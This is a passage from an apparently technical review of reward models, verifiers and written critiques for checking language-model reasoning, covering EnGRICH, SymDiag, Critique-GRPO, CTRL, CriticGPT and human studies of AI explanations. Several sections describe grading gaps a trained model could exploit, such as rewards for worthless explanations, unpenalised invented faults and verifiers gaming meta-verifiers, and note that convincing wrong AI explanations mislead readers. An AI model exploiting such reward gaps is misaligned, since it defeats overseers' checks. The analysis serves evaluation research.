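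The better reward models also produced better policies. An 8B policy model averaged 53.9 on eight benchmarks before it was trained with a reward model. Its average rose to 59.4 with the 14B reward model trained only on preferences, and to 61.7 with the one trained on reasons as well. With 8B reward models, the averages were 57.6 and 59.7.

Lai and colleagues also argue that matching reasons predict how well a reward model will train a policy, while correct preferences barely do. On HelpSteer3, they report correlations of 0.95 for matching reasons and 0.37 for preference accuracy. The gap depends heavily on one reward model, RRM-32B. It chose preferences about as accurately as an untrained Qwen3-14B, but 59.0% of its correct choices had mismatched reasons, and the policy trained with it deteriorated. Calculated from the paper's full results for the six other reward models, the correlations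 are 0.90 and 0.81. Reasons still predict slightly better, but preference accuracy is also useful.

The reference critiques are a larger weakness. Gemini-3-Pro wrote them for most of the data after it was shown which answer was supposed to win. The test with forced verdicts showed that a model can readily justify a verdict it is given, so some references may themselves be rationalizations. HelpSteer3 is a partial exception because Gemini merged reasons written by people into one critique. Gemini-3-Pro also graded the benchmark results, and its own mismatch rates were the lowest of any model, between 1.6% and 5.6%.

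Lai and colleagues acknowledge that two people can have different good reasons for the same preference, but argue that the right reasons must be fairly objective because strong models such as GPT-5 match the references closely. That inference is risky, since strong language models may share biases that people don't have.

#### Learning what a critique should cover

*EnGRICH* (October 2026) makes more use of human critiques, but only 12,000 of its 60,000 training pairs of answers have them. The other 48,000 have only a preferred answer. The researchers use the pairs with critiques to train two helper models. One predicts the points that a good critique of a pair should cover. The other labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique.

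With m matched points, u missing and e incorrect, the critique's score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A false statement lowers the score more than an omission does. A critique that matches three points out of five, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. It would have scored 0.75 if it had omitted the wrong point too.

The reward is 0 for a wrong preference and 1 + λq for a right one, where q is the explanation's score. The rewards in DeepSeekMath-V2 and R-Align multiply the explanation's score by the verdict's, but this one adds them, so a right preference with bad reasons can still be rewarded. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the model judges a pair four times. Two preferences are wrong and get 0, one is right with good reasons (q = 0.8) and gets 1.4, and one is right with worthless reasons (q = 0) and gets 1. The average is 0.6, so training makes the worthless explanation more likely.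 It becomes less likely only when enough of the other responses reach the right preference for better reasons.

Another gap is that the training score counts only points on the predicted list, so a critique is not penalised for adding an invented fault that isn't on the list. The measure the same researchers use to evaluate critiques, described earlier, does penalise extra claims.

If all of the model's preferences for a pair are wrong, the model normally learns nothing from them. The training program therefore gives the model the list of points and the labels for one failed critique, and prompts it to try again. The program withholds the right preference so that the model can't simply switch its answer. If the new attempt succeeds, it replaces the failed one.

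For the 48,000 pairs without critiques, the helper that predicts the points learns from preferences alone. It gets a higher reward when its list of points ranks critiques that prefer the right answer above those that prefer the wrong one. This extends scarce human feedback to many more subjects, but a list could produce the correct ranking by rewarding a superficial cue that happens to accompany the preferred answers. Continued training on the human critiques limits this risk.

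The method improved results on all seven reward-model benchmarks with both models tested, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B. Developers can discard the helpers after training, so a judgement takes no more compute than before.

### Translating steps into logic

Instead of grading prose, a developer can translate each step into a formal statement and let a program test it. SymDiag, the system by Cui and colleagues that returns an error label with evidence, does this in Prolog, a programming language for logic. The solver receives everything established before step i, written P, along with constraints C such as "x is positive". It then looks for a case in which these hold but the step's claim φ is false:

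$$P_{i-1} \wedge C_{i-1} \wedge \neg\varphi_i$$

If there is such a case, it is a counterexample, and the step doesn't follow. In the first step of the earlier example, P is 3(x − 4) = 18 and φ is 3x − 4 = 18. The value x = 10 makes the original equation true, but 3 × 10 − 4 is 26, not 18. A student can confirm this by substitution without trusting the solver or knowing any logic.

A counterexample of this kind is also a more faithful explanation than prose, because its existence is the reason the solver rejected the step. This guarantee doesn't cover the earlier translation of the step into the solver's formal language, which is done by a language model.

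The solver also tests whether the accumulated statements can all be true together. They can't once the false line is added, because one equation requires x = 10 and the other x = 22/3. Anything follows from a contradiction, so 3x = 22 would pass the first test and fail the second. Therefore, only the first failure in a solution is easy to interpret.

#### Errors in the translation

A failed test can come from bad reasoning or from a bad translation of that reasoning into Prolog. To tell these apart, SymDiag translates each solution twice, once directly and once after restating each step more strictly to expose hidden assumptions. A component called the Self-Auditor compares the two programs and tries small rewrites that fit the original wording. If the failure disappears, the Self-Auditor attributes it to the translation.

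The share of cases that passed through the pipeline without an error rose from 53.4% before any auditing to 81.4% after several rounds of feedback. Nearly all of the improvement came from reducing syntax errors, which fell from 20.1% of cases to almost none, and crashes, which fell from 5.5% to below 1%. Logic errors, the remaining failures, fell from about 21% to about 18%.

A translation that runs but has the wrong meaning is more dangerous than one that fails to run. If a solution contains 3x − 4 = 18 where the writer meant 3(x − 4) = 18, a language model might encode the intended equation, and the step would pass. SymDiag accepts a solution if every step passes in at least one of the two approved programs, so one translation that corrects a mistake can be enough to hide it.

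Solvers can be too strict for ordinary reasoning, which leaves out premises that every reader would supply. A solver treats each omission as a gap. In subjects such as law or biology, many steps also depend on facts or degrees of plausibility that a short logic program can't capture.

Cui and colleagues tested SymDiag on 240 manually audited solutions, 30 from each of eight datasets in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. SymDiag had to separate sound reasoning from unsound, which the paper calls "faithful" and "unfaithful". It had the best F1 score on every dataset and scored 70.7 overall. The methods it beat included a vote among several judges that used the same model, gpt-oss-120b, and a similar amount of computation.

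The scores are modest in absolute terms. If half of the solutions were unsound and F1 measured how well a method found them, a method that flagged every solution would score 66.7. Each dataset has only 30 solutions, so a few different verdicts could change the ranking on any one dataset. The test covers verdicts on whole solutions and doesn't measure how often the error label or the counterexample was right.

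When Cui and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, removing the solver's step checks hurt performance most. In GenPRM, by contrast, running code added little once the verifier had written a prose analysis. The difference may be because a solver helps more with logic puzzles and general knowledge questions than with school mathematics, or because the judging prompts in SymDiag's comparison were weaker.

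A model's prose explanation can be wrong even when the formal claim beside it is correct. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, small language models learned to write an explanation of some code together with a structured claim about it. Extra training tied the model's internal state during the explanation to the answer of an automatic checker, and a simple classifier could then recover that answer from the internal state 98.6% of the time. The structured claims were correct, but the fluent explanations described unrelated algorithms. Developers who show users a model's description of a counterexample should also show the counterexample itself.

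### Tying named criteria to steps

Written criteria are easier than logic to apply to informal reasoning. Xie and colleagues prepared a list of criteria for each of 16,000 mathematics problems. GPT-5 attempted each problem several times, a program separated the right answers from the wrong ones, and GPT-5 compared the two groups and wrote criteria that distinguished them. "Suggest" criteria describe standard good practice, "pitfall" criteria describe likely mistakes, and "bonus" criteria give credit for extras such as a second method.

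During training, gpt-oss-20b judges whether the policy model's solution meets each criterion and records the step concerned. Suggestions can add up to 0.8 points in total and bonuses up to 1, while pitfalls can subtract up to 1. Each type's total is divided equally among its criteria.

Suppose the list for 3(x − 4) = 18 has four suggestions and two pitfalls, one of which is "multiplies only the first term in the bracket". Each suggestion is then worth 0.2 and each pitfall −0.5. The first step of the faulty solution gets −0.5 for this pitfall, and each later step that meets one suggestion about isolating x gets 0.2. The pitfall's name explains the low score, and a reader can check whether the step commits it.

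The method then adjusts the points as GRPO does, but separately for each step, by comparing it with the same-numbered step in other solutions to the problem. If every solution makes the same mistake in its first step, the adjusted reward for that step is 0 in each, so the mistake isn't penalized. Matching steps by number also assumes that they do similar work, but one solution might expand the bracket first while another divides by 3.

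The main baseline, Rubrics as Rewards, also uses criteria but combines them into one reward for the whole response. The first two columns show average accuracy over six mathematics sets, and the third shows how often the 8B model got stuck repeating or rechecking its work on AIME 2025:

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Looping, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria combined for the whole response | 69.0% | 73.1% | 48.1% |
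| Criteria tied to steps | 72.5% | 75.8% | 26.5% |

Tying criteria to steps seems to help, although the gain at 32B comes almost entirely from two of the six sets. Xie and colleagues also had a language model check every step of one solution to each AIME 2025 problem. With step rewards, all 14 solutions with right answers had only correct steps, compared with 10 of 12 for the baseline. This is encouraging, but the difference comes from only two flawed solutions.

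These experiments measure the policy model, not how often the judge matched the right criterion to the right step. A fixed list of criteria also limits what the judge can detect. A new kind of mistake matches no pitfall, so it isn't penalized, and an unusual but valid method may match none of the suggestions. The pitfalls came from GPT-5's failures, and a much weaker 8B model may fail in other ways. The judge also records only one step per criterion, so a mistake that occurs twice counts once.

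An advantage of specific criteria is that people can agree on how to apply them. In a study by Ball, five annotators judged 500 outputs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.42 when asked whether medical advice was good, and 0.73 when asked whether it kept to an approved list of drugs and flagged known risks. They scored 0.98 when they ran a program that tested the rule, but they were then mostly reporting the program's answer.

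### Coverage, cost and the checker's own mistakes

The methods leave different kinds of error undetected:

| Method | Judges | Checks reasons against | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Whole proofs | A meta-verifier trained on expert grades | Faults that the verifier never lists |
| Lai and colleagues | Pairs of answers | A reference critique | False remarks beside the expected reason |
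| *EnGRICH* | Pairs of answers | Points learned partly from human critiques | Invented faults that aren't on the list |
| Cui and colleagues | Single steps | A logic solver | Mistakes that the translation repairs |
| Xie and colleagues | Single steps | Criteria written in advance | Mistakes that no criterion names |

Grading explanations during training can be used on the widest range of subjects, because a model can comment on anything it can read. But the three systems that do this all judge whole proofs or answers, so their results may not carry over to explanations of single steps. The logic solver and the criteria work on steps, but they cover only what someone has formalised or written down.

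The methods also differ in when they require extra work. Meta-verification and reference critiques take a lot of computation during training, when a second model has to read every explanation, but afterwards the verifier can work alone. SymDiag uses a 120B model to produce two translations and an audit for each solution it checks. Xie and colleagues had to prepare a new list for every problem, which is practical for a training set but not for new questions from users.

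Every method also requires trusting another component that can be wrong. Lai and colleagues' reward model was trained on grades from gpt-oss-120b, which agreed with Gemini-3-Pro's grades at an F1 of 84 to 91, depending on the dataset. Gemini's grades depended on references that Gemini had mostly written itself. Adding another model to check Gemini would not remove the problem, because that model could also be wrong.

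The extra layer can still be worthwhile if its task is easier than the one below it. Finding a gap in a ten-page proof may take hours, while checking the claim that "line 40 divides by zero" takes a minute. Shao and colleagues rely on this difference, and found that models need fewer examples to learn meta-verification than verification. The advantage is smaller for a vague objection such as "the argument lacks rigour", which may take as long to check as the proof.

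Developers can measure how often a checker errs by giving it explanations they know are false. They could take proofs with a known error, write analyses that reject each proof for a false reason, and count how many of these analyses the meta-verifier accepts. They could then repeat the count after the verifier has trained against the meta-verifier, to see whether it has learned to exploit the meta-verifier's remaining mistakes. A solver-based system needs a similar test of its translations, using false steps that a reader would be tempted to correct.

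## What can a reasoning model do with a critique that it cannot do with a score?

A low score can get a faulty step rejected, but a critique can also help the policy model correct it. In the earlier example, a model given only a low score for 3x − 4 = 18 may repeat the mistake. If a critique adds that the 3 multiplies both terms in the bracket, the model can write 3x − 12 = 18.

*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much critiques could shorten the search for a correct solution. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with four options, only one of which is right. A model that learns only whether its finished solution is right may have to try about a million solutions (4¹⁰). If a critic always locates the first error, the model can fix one step at a time in about 40 attempts. If the critic also supplies the correction, the model needs only about ten.

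Step scores can also locate the first error, so in this idealised problem a written critique is needed only to reduce the number of attempts from 40 to ten. StepWiser's search improved accuracy using rejections without explanations, which shows that location alone is useful.

### The critique-and-revise loop

Most systems that use critiques this way follow the same procedure:

1. The policy model writes a solution.
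2. A critic reads the problem and the solution, then writes a critique.
3. If the critic finds no fault, or the loop has reached its maximum number of rounds, the current solution is final.
4. Otherwise, the policy model reads the problem, its solution and the critique, and writes a new solution, which goes back to the critic.

The critic can be a separate model or the policy model with a different prompt.

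Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, describe the loop with two probabilities. Let k be the chance that a right solution stays right after a revision, and f the chance that a wrong one becomes right. If a is the share of solutions that are right before a round, the share afterwards is

$$a' = ak + (1 - a)f$$

In their example, a strong critic has k = 0.9 and f = 0.3, meaning that a right answer stays right 90% of the time and a wrong one gets fixed 30% of the time. A policy model that starts at 10% accuracy reaches 36% after one round and approaches 75% after many. But a model that starts at 90% falls to 84% after one round, because so few of its answers are wrong that revision breaks more than it fixes. The real probabilities change with the problem and the round, but the formula shows why a critic that helps a weak model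 can harm a strong one.

### The IMO 2025 pipeline

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used such a loop to write proofs for that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The same model acts as solver and verifier. It writes a proof, tries to improve it, and then, as verifier, writes a "bug report" that checks every step and sorts the faults into two kinds:

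- A critical error is a false statement or fallacy that breaks the argument. The verifier skips later steps that depend on it but still checks independent parts of the proof.
- A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks enough support. The verifier assumes that its conclusion holds and checks the rest.

The verifier is instructed not to correct the faults, so the solver has to repair them itself. An optional review first removes mistaken objections from the report. If the solver still disagrees with an objection, it can reword the proof to prevent the misunderstanding. The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes five checks in a row.

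Huang and Yang report solving five of the six problems with each of three models. The baselines come from MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics competitions. It had each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose one for human grading:

| Model | Best of 32, share of marks | Pipeline, problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 |
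| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 |

The paper lists the pipeline's accuracy as about 85.7%, although five of six problems is 83.3%. All three models failed on Problem 6. In early runs, Gemini received hints to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2, but it later solved both without hints, using more computation.

The strongest evidence comes from MathArena's own run of the public code on a 2025 competition for university students. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the pipeline and 57.7% without it. Among the 434 human competitors, those scores would have ranked 3rd and 92nd.

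These results support the pipeline as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of the critiques. The solver revises its first draft before it sees a bug report, and Huang and Yang noticed better proofs after this revision. They attribute the improvement to a second budget of reasoning tokens, since Gemini almost always used up its first one. They also repeated the whole procedure until they obtained a solution, so the comparison with 32 samples doesn't control for computation.

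They have no quantitative results on the verifier's effectiveness. In their experience, it seldom misses critical errors, and those it reports nearly always require some revision. It also reports gaps that a mathematician would consider trivial.

The value of passing five checks is hard to judge without the verifier's error rates. If the verifier wrongly objected to a valid proof one time in ten, the proof would pass all five checks only 59% of the time. Repeated checks also give less protection when they tend to miss the same errors, as Kong and colleagues found with their own verifier. DeepSeekMath-V2 refines proofs in a similar loop, but its verifier was trained and tested against expert scores.

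### Verbal critiques on AIME 2025

*Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) tested step-by-step critiques without training any model. The critic labels each step correct, partially correct or incorrect, and gives a "targeted correction" for incorrect steps. The policy model keeps the correct steps and rewrites the rest, repeating this up to a limit set between one and four rounds.

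The abstract describes policy models rising from "11.7–26.7%" to "63.3–90.0%" on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. No model rose from 11.7% to 90%. The two ends of those ranges belong to different models:

| Critic | Policy model | Policy model alone | Critic alone | Best result with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano, high effort | GPT-5.4 Nano, low effort | 26.7% | 26.7% | 90.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS 20B | 11.7% | 89.2% | 70.0% |
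| GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B | 11.7% | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | Nemotron-3-Super | 90.2% | 92.7% | 80.0% |

The model that started at 11.7% had two far stronger critics, and both would have scored higher by answering the problems themselves. A critic that can solve the problem and is told to supply corrections can also pass on much of the solution, so the gain doesn't show that diagnosing errors helped.

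The 90.0% result is only 1.1 points above the 88.9% scored by a majority vote over five attempts by the same policy model, with no critic. If independent attempts are right 26.7% of the time, a vote over five should be right on at most about half of the problems, even if no two wrong answers agree. The 26.7% was probably measured under different conditions, in which case most of the 63-point rise from 26.7% to 90.0% did not come from critiques. The 88.9% also can't come from a single run on 30 problems, since 26 right answers give 86.7% and 27 give 90.0%.

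Chen also compares the method with Reflexion, in which the critic sees only the final answer and writes two or three general sentences. Step-level critiques beat Reflexion by 8.5 points on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), 10.0 on AIME and 12.1 on LiveCodeBench (programming). Chen attributes the gap to the level of detail, but the step-level critic also reads the whole solution and may supply corrections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detail. The step-level results also use whichever number of rounds scored best on the test itself.

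In five of the eleven cases with a baseline, even the best result with critiques was below the policy model's own score. Nemotron-3-Super's score on LiveCodeBench fell the most, from 78.9% to 15.4%. Chen argues that a critic can't see coding errors because they appear only when the program runs. That could explain a lack of improvement, but a fall of more than 60 points suggests that critiques damaged working programs or that something else in the set-up went wrong.

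Chen reports a correlation of 0.90 between the critic's lead over the policy model and the gain. The correlation calculated from all eleven cases in the paper's table is 0.64, and the largest gain came with a lead of zero. Each result comes from a single run.

### Using critiques to train the policy model

A critique can also help during reinforcement learning when every solution to a problem is wrong, which leaves GRPO without a learning signal. In Critique-GRPO, the model then uses critiques to revise its failed solutions, and the method adds one revision, preferably a correct one, to the group.

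Suppose seven original solutions fail and the revision succeeds. The average reward is 0.125, so the revision gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. Unlike the formula given earlier, this version doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The training also gives extra weight to unlikely tokens in the revision, so that the model learns more from unfamiliar methods. The update treats the revision as an answer to the original question, without the critique in the input, so the model doesn't need a critic after training.

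The table gives average accuracy over eight sets of mathematics, science and general questions. GPT-4o wrote the step-by-step critiques, and Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that uses only rewards:

| Feedback during training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only (Dr. GRPO) | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Rewards and "The generated solution is incorrect" | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Rewards, the same message and the right answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
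| Rewards and step-by-step critiques | 47.1% | 68.3% |

A stronger critic wasn't necessary. Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% when it critiqued its own solutions, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 48.0% with critiques from a specialised 7B critic. Lengthening the critiques from about 680 tokens to 2,080 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average from 47.1% to 46.0%.

Two other projects use critiques in training without requiring them at test time. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) trains a policy model to imitate its own critique-guided revisions, and one round of revision was enough. In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) have a larger model critique a student model's answers and write improved ones. The student learns to produce the improved answer from the question, its own answer and the critique. With Llama-3.1-8B as the student, this method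 scored 5.4 points higher on mathematics than training the student to write the critiques.

### Does the content of the critique cause the gain?

A policy model that revises its answer gets another attempt and more computation, which could improve the answer regardless of the critique's content. Researchers can test for this by replacing the critique with a bare "wrong, try again", a critique of another solution, or enough extra samples to use the same computation.

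Zhang and colleagues ran the bare-message test for *Critique-GRPO*. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B still failed about 29% of its training questions in all four attempts. The team asked it to revise these failures with different kinds of feedback, and did the same for two other models:

| Feedback | Qwen2.5-7B, failed questions fixed | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
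| "The generated solution is incorrect" | 7.1% | 8.7% | 11.2% |
| The same message and the right answer | 6.9% | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Step-by-step critique | 55.4% | 20.0% | 67.0% |

Each bare message also gives the model another attempt, so a second try alone can't explain the large gains in the last row. The critique's content clearly mattered, but perhaps not its diagnosis of the errors. In the paper's printed example, the critique goes through the student's errors, then outlines the correct method and gives the final answer, 7/25. The right answer alone hardly helped, so the model may have followed the outlined method instead of repairing its own.

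Better controls would prevent the critic from giving the solution away. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) includes a version that removes any comment containing the reference answer if the student's solution doesn't contain it, though the critic can still describe the method. It also includes one version with only the answer and another with a generic request to check the reasoning and redo it.

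The benefit of detailed critiques shrinks once training is complete. With Qwen2.5-7B, Critique-GRPO scores 4.4 points higher than Dr. GRPO. The bare message accounts for 2.0 of those points, and full critiques add the other 2.5 (the figures are rounded). Nearly three-quarters of that 2.5 comes from three more correct answers among 40 AMC problems and two more among 30 AIME problems. In a separate test that added the parts of the method one at a time, the extra weight on unlikely tokens contributed 3.1 points and critique-guided revisions contributed 0.6.

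Two other findings support the view that a critique's content matters. When Zhang and colleagues swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques' conclusions, training became unstable and results got worse, so the model wasn't simply benefiting from extra text. In the same revision loop, GenPRM's critiques helped policy models much more than a general-purpose reasoning model's critiques did.

Based on controlled tests, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues likewise attribute their gains to critiques that are specific and relevant to the student model's answer. Their result concerns what the student learns from critiques during training, since it is given none when tested.

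The evidence from equal sampling is weaker. In Chen's tests, critiques beat a vote over five attempts by 1.1 points on AIME, 5.0 on GPQA Diamond and 8.3 on LiveCodeBench. But the vote on GPQA scored 89.9%, below the 92.8% listed for a single attempt, which again suggests that the baselines came from a different setup. Four rounds of critiques also cost 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as the vote.

Even with good controls, researchers need to check whether the policy model followed the critique. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tested this on writing tasks. When they replaced a small critic with a larger one, the judge gpt-oss-120b rated the critiques higher, but the revisions improved only slightly more on average. When they kept the critiques fixed and used a larger model for the revisions, it followed the advice more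 closely and improved its text much more.

A good critique can fail because the policy model can't carry it out, and a capable model may improve its answer without following a poor critique. Judgements of writing quality are less reliable than checks of mathematical answers, but the same problem could affect mathematics. For example, a small model may be told that its proof needs a stronger induction hypothesis but be unable to find one.

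### False critiques and right answers

A bare score can lead a program to choose the wrong solution, but it leaves the solutions unchanged. A false critique can make the policy model replace a right solution with a wrong one. Xie and colleagues counted both kinds of change for CTRL, their method for training critics of computer programs. The policy model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved 7.9% of CodeContests problems on its own. The middle columns show shares of all problems:

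| Critic | Rounds | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy model itself | 1 | 2.3% | 1.8% | 8.4% |
| CTRL, supervised training only | 1 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| CTRL, with reinforcement learning | 1 | 4.7% | 0.9% | 11.8% |
| The policy model itself | 5 | 3.8% | 2.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7.0% | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| CTRL, with reinforcement learning | 5 | 9.2% | 0.9% | 16.2% |

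Losing 1.8% of all problems means losing nearly a quarter of the programs that were right to begin with. On MBPP+, an easier set on which the policy model started at 77.8%, five rounds with GPT-4o as critic fixed 4.3% of programs and broke 7.6%, leaving accuracy at 74.6%. The formula for the loop predicts this when a model starts with many right answers.

CTRL trains its critic in two stages. The critic first learns to imitate critiques written with access to test results, which the critic won't have later. It then learns through GRPO, where the reward is 1 if the policy model's revised program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, even if the original program worked.

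The supervised critic judged whether programs were correct almost as well as the final critic, with average F1 scores of 68.6 and 69.1 respectively, but revisions based on its critiques broke more than three times as many correct programs. The final critic's improvement probably came more from better advice than from better verdicts.

Test results also helped more with an explanation. Giving the policy model the raw results raised accuracy from 7.9% to 9.0%. Having a model first write a critique based on the same results raised it to 11.8% and broke no working programs. This shows that even reliable feedback can be hard for a model to use in raw form, although the two methods didn't use equal computation, because writing the critique takes extra tokens.

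Rewarding a critic for successful revisions is an older idea. *RL4F* (2023) used this reward to train critics that helped a fixed GPT-3 repair its outputs. *RefCritic* (2025) also rewards correct judgements, and its critiques led to better revised answers on hard mathematics sets. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains critics for judgement and helpfulness in two stages. None of these rewards directly requires a critique to be true, so a critic could earn one by writing out a solution alongside a false diagnosis.

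Kim and colleagues designed their reward to reduce this risk. A judge reads the original answer, the critique and the revision, then assesses whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the policy model followed it, and whether the answer improved in that respect. Critiques from an 8B critic trained with this reward led to better revisions than those from a 120B critic without this training. The judge can still be wrong about whether a weakness is real, which would make the reward wrong too.

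A critic also doesn't have to be stronger than the policy model to be useful. On CodeContests, five rounds of critiques from CTRL's 32B critic raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 20.6% to 25.5%, while GPT-4o's own critiques left it unchanged. Xie and colleagues did not compare this gain with that from using the same compute to generate extra independent programs and choose among them. They compared critiques with independent sampling only in a simulation, where even a weak critic fixed 15% of wrong solutions per round. In the real test with Qwen2.5-Coder, CTRL's trained critic fixed about 5%.

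## Do critiques help people find errors in a model's reasoning?

A critique is useful if people judge a solution more accurately with it than with only a score or no help. A full test needs three groups judging the same solutions. One sees the solution alone, one also sees the verifier's scores, and one also sees its explanations. The best-known user studies compare explanations with no help or with other reading material, and leave out the group that sees scores without explanations. They also cover summaries, code and factual claims, so they are indirect evidence about whether critiques help people check steps in a mathematical argument.

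### Finding planted flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to critique summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). They then asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in a summary of a longer passage. Some labelers worked without critiques. Others saw up to eight critiques by the model, each with the model's estimate of how helpful it was, and could adopt a critique with one click.

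On summaries written by a model, unassisted labelers found a flaw 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With critiques, they found a flaw 78% of the time and gave 4.9. That alone doesn't show better judgement, because the labelers may have adopted false critiques. The team therefore had people write misleading summaries with a deliberate flaw. The same writers later checked what the labelers had found:

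| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws listed per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of listed flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Critiques raised the share of planted flaws that labelers found by 18 points, about 2.5 times the standard error, so the rise is unlikely to be chance. Even with critiques, the labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws. They also listed more flaws at about the same accuracy, so the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

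Saunders and colleagues told labelers to read only as much of the passage as they needed. This may have increased the benefit of critiques, because a critique could point to something in a part that an unassisted labeler had skipped.

### CriticGPT and the invented bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved the test to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. To get programs with known errors, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's Python answers and describe each bug as if they had caught it in code review. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the team didn't strictly enforce this.

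CriticGPT is a GPT-4 model trained to write critiques by reinforcement learning on contractors' ratings. In one example, a function is meant to open only files inside the directory "/safedir", but it only checks whether the file's path starts with those characters. CriticGPT quotes the check and warns that a directory with a similar name would also pass. A reader can confirm this in seconds with a path such as "/safedir2/notes.txt".

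The human reviewers came from the pool that labels ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT with a prompt both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred the model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

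In the teamwork test, contractors started from a review written by CriticGPT. They often kept or deleted its comments, and less often edited them or added new ones. The teams' reviews were more comprehensive than those by contractors alone. They were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own reviews but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, so the people contributed mainly by removing bad objections. According to OpenAI, a second contractor preferred the team's review to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time.

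Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more false claims. To control the balance, McAleese and colleagues generate 28 critiques for each answer and keep the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

The reward score is a model's prediction of contractors' ratings. A higher λ favours critiques with more objections. The team could not say which balance is best for readers, and described the rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints as still "quite high".

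Another result, which is easy to overinterpret, comes from running CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor read the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second contractors who saw no critique gave substantially lower ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers.

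Part of that gap may come from which answers CriticGPT flagged. Suppose it had raised a problem in a quarter of the answers, including every one that a second contractor would have marked down. Contractors would then have marked down 24% of the flagged answers even without reading the critiques, and a score alone could have selected the same answers. Isolating the effect of the critiques would require some contractors to rate the flagged answers without seeing the critiques.

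The main experiments measure the quality of written reviews, not how accurately contractors would accept or reject the code. McAleese and colleagues say that an ideal test would train models on labels made with and without the critic. They also warn that a critic could give many labelers the same bias, which training might amplify.

### When the explanation is wrong

A labeler who deletes a critic's false comments gets most of the benefit and little of the harm, but ordinary readers may be less careful. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether factual claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive, and half were false. Each participant judged 20 claims with one kind of help, and 16 participants received each kind.

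One group saw an explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) that included its verdict on the claim, and another saw ten passages from Wikipedia. Overall accuracy was 74% with explanations, 73% with passages and 59% with neither. People took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages.

ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. Splitting the results by whether it was right shows what the averages conceal:

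| Shown with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| One explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people judged claims less accurately than chance. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have noticed anything unusual. Several wrote that the explanation looked convincing, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

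The table also allows a rough estimate of how accurate an explainer has to be. If a is the share of claims it gets right and the accuracies in the table stay fixed, explanations beat passages when

$$0.87a + 0.35(1-a) > 0.79a + 0.54(1-a),$$

which requires a to be above about 0.70. To beat no help at all, 0.35 is enough. These thresholds come from small groups and won't transfer directly to mathematics, but they show why an explanation can help on average and still be dangerous on the cases where the verifier fails.

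Giving participants arguments both for and against a claim reduced the harm from wrong explanations, but it also removed much of the benefit of right ones. Participants had to choose between two fluent arguments, one of which could rest on an invented fact. For example, ChatGPT's argument for the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins repeated the wrong rank.

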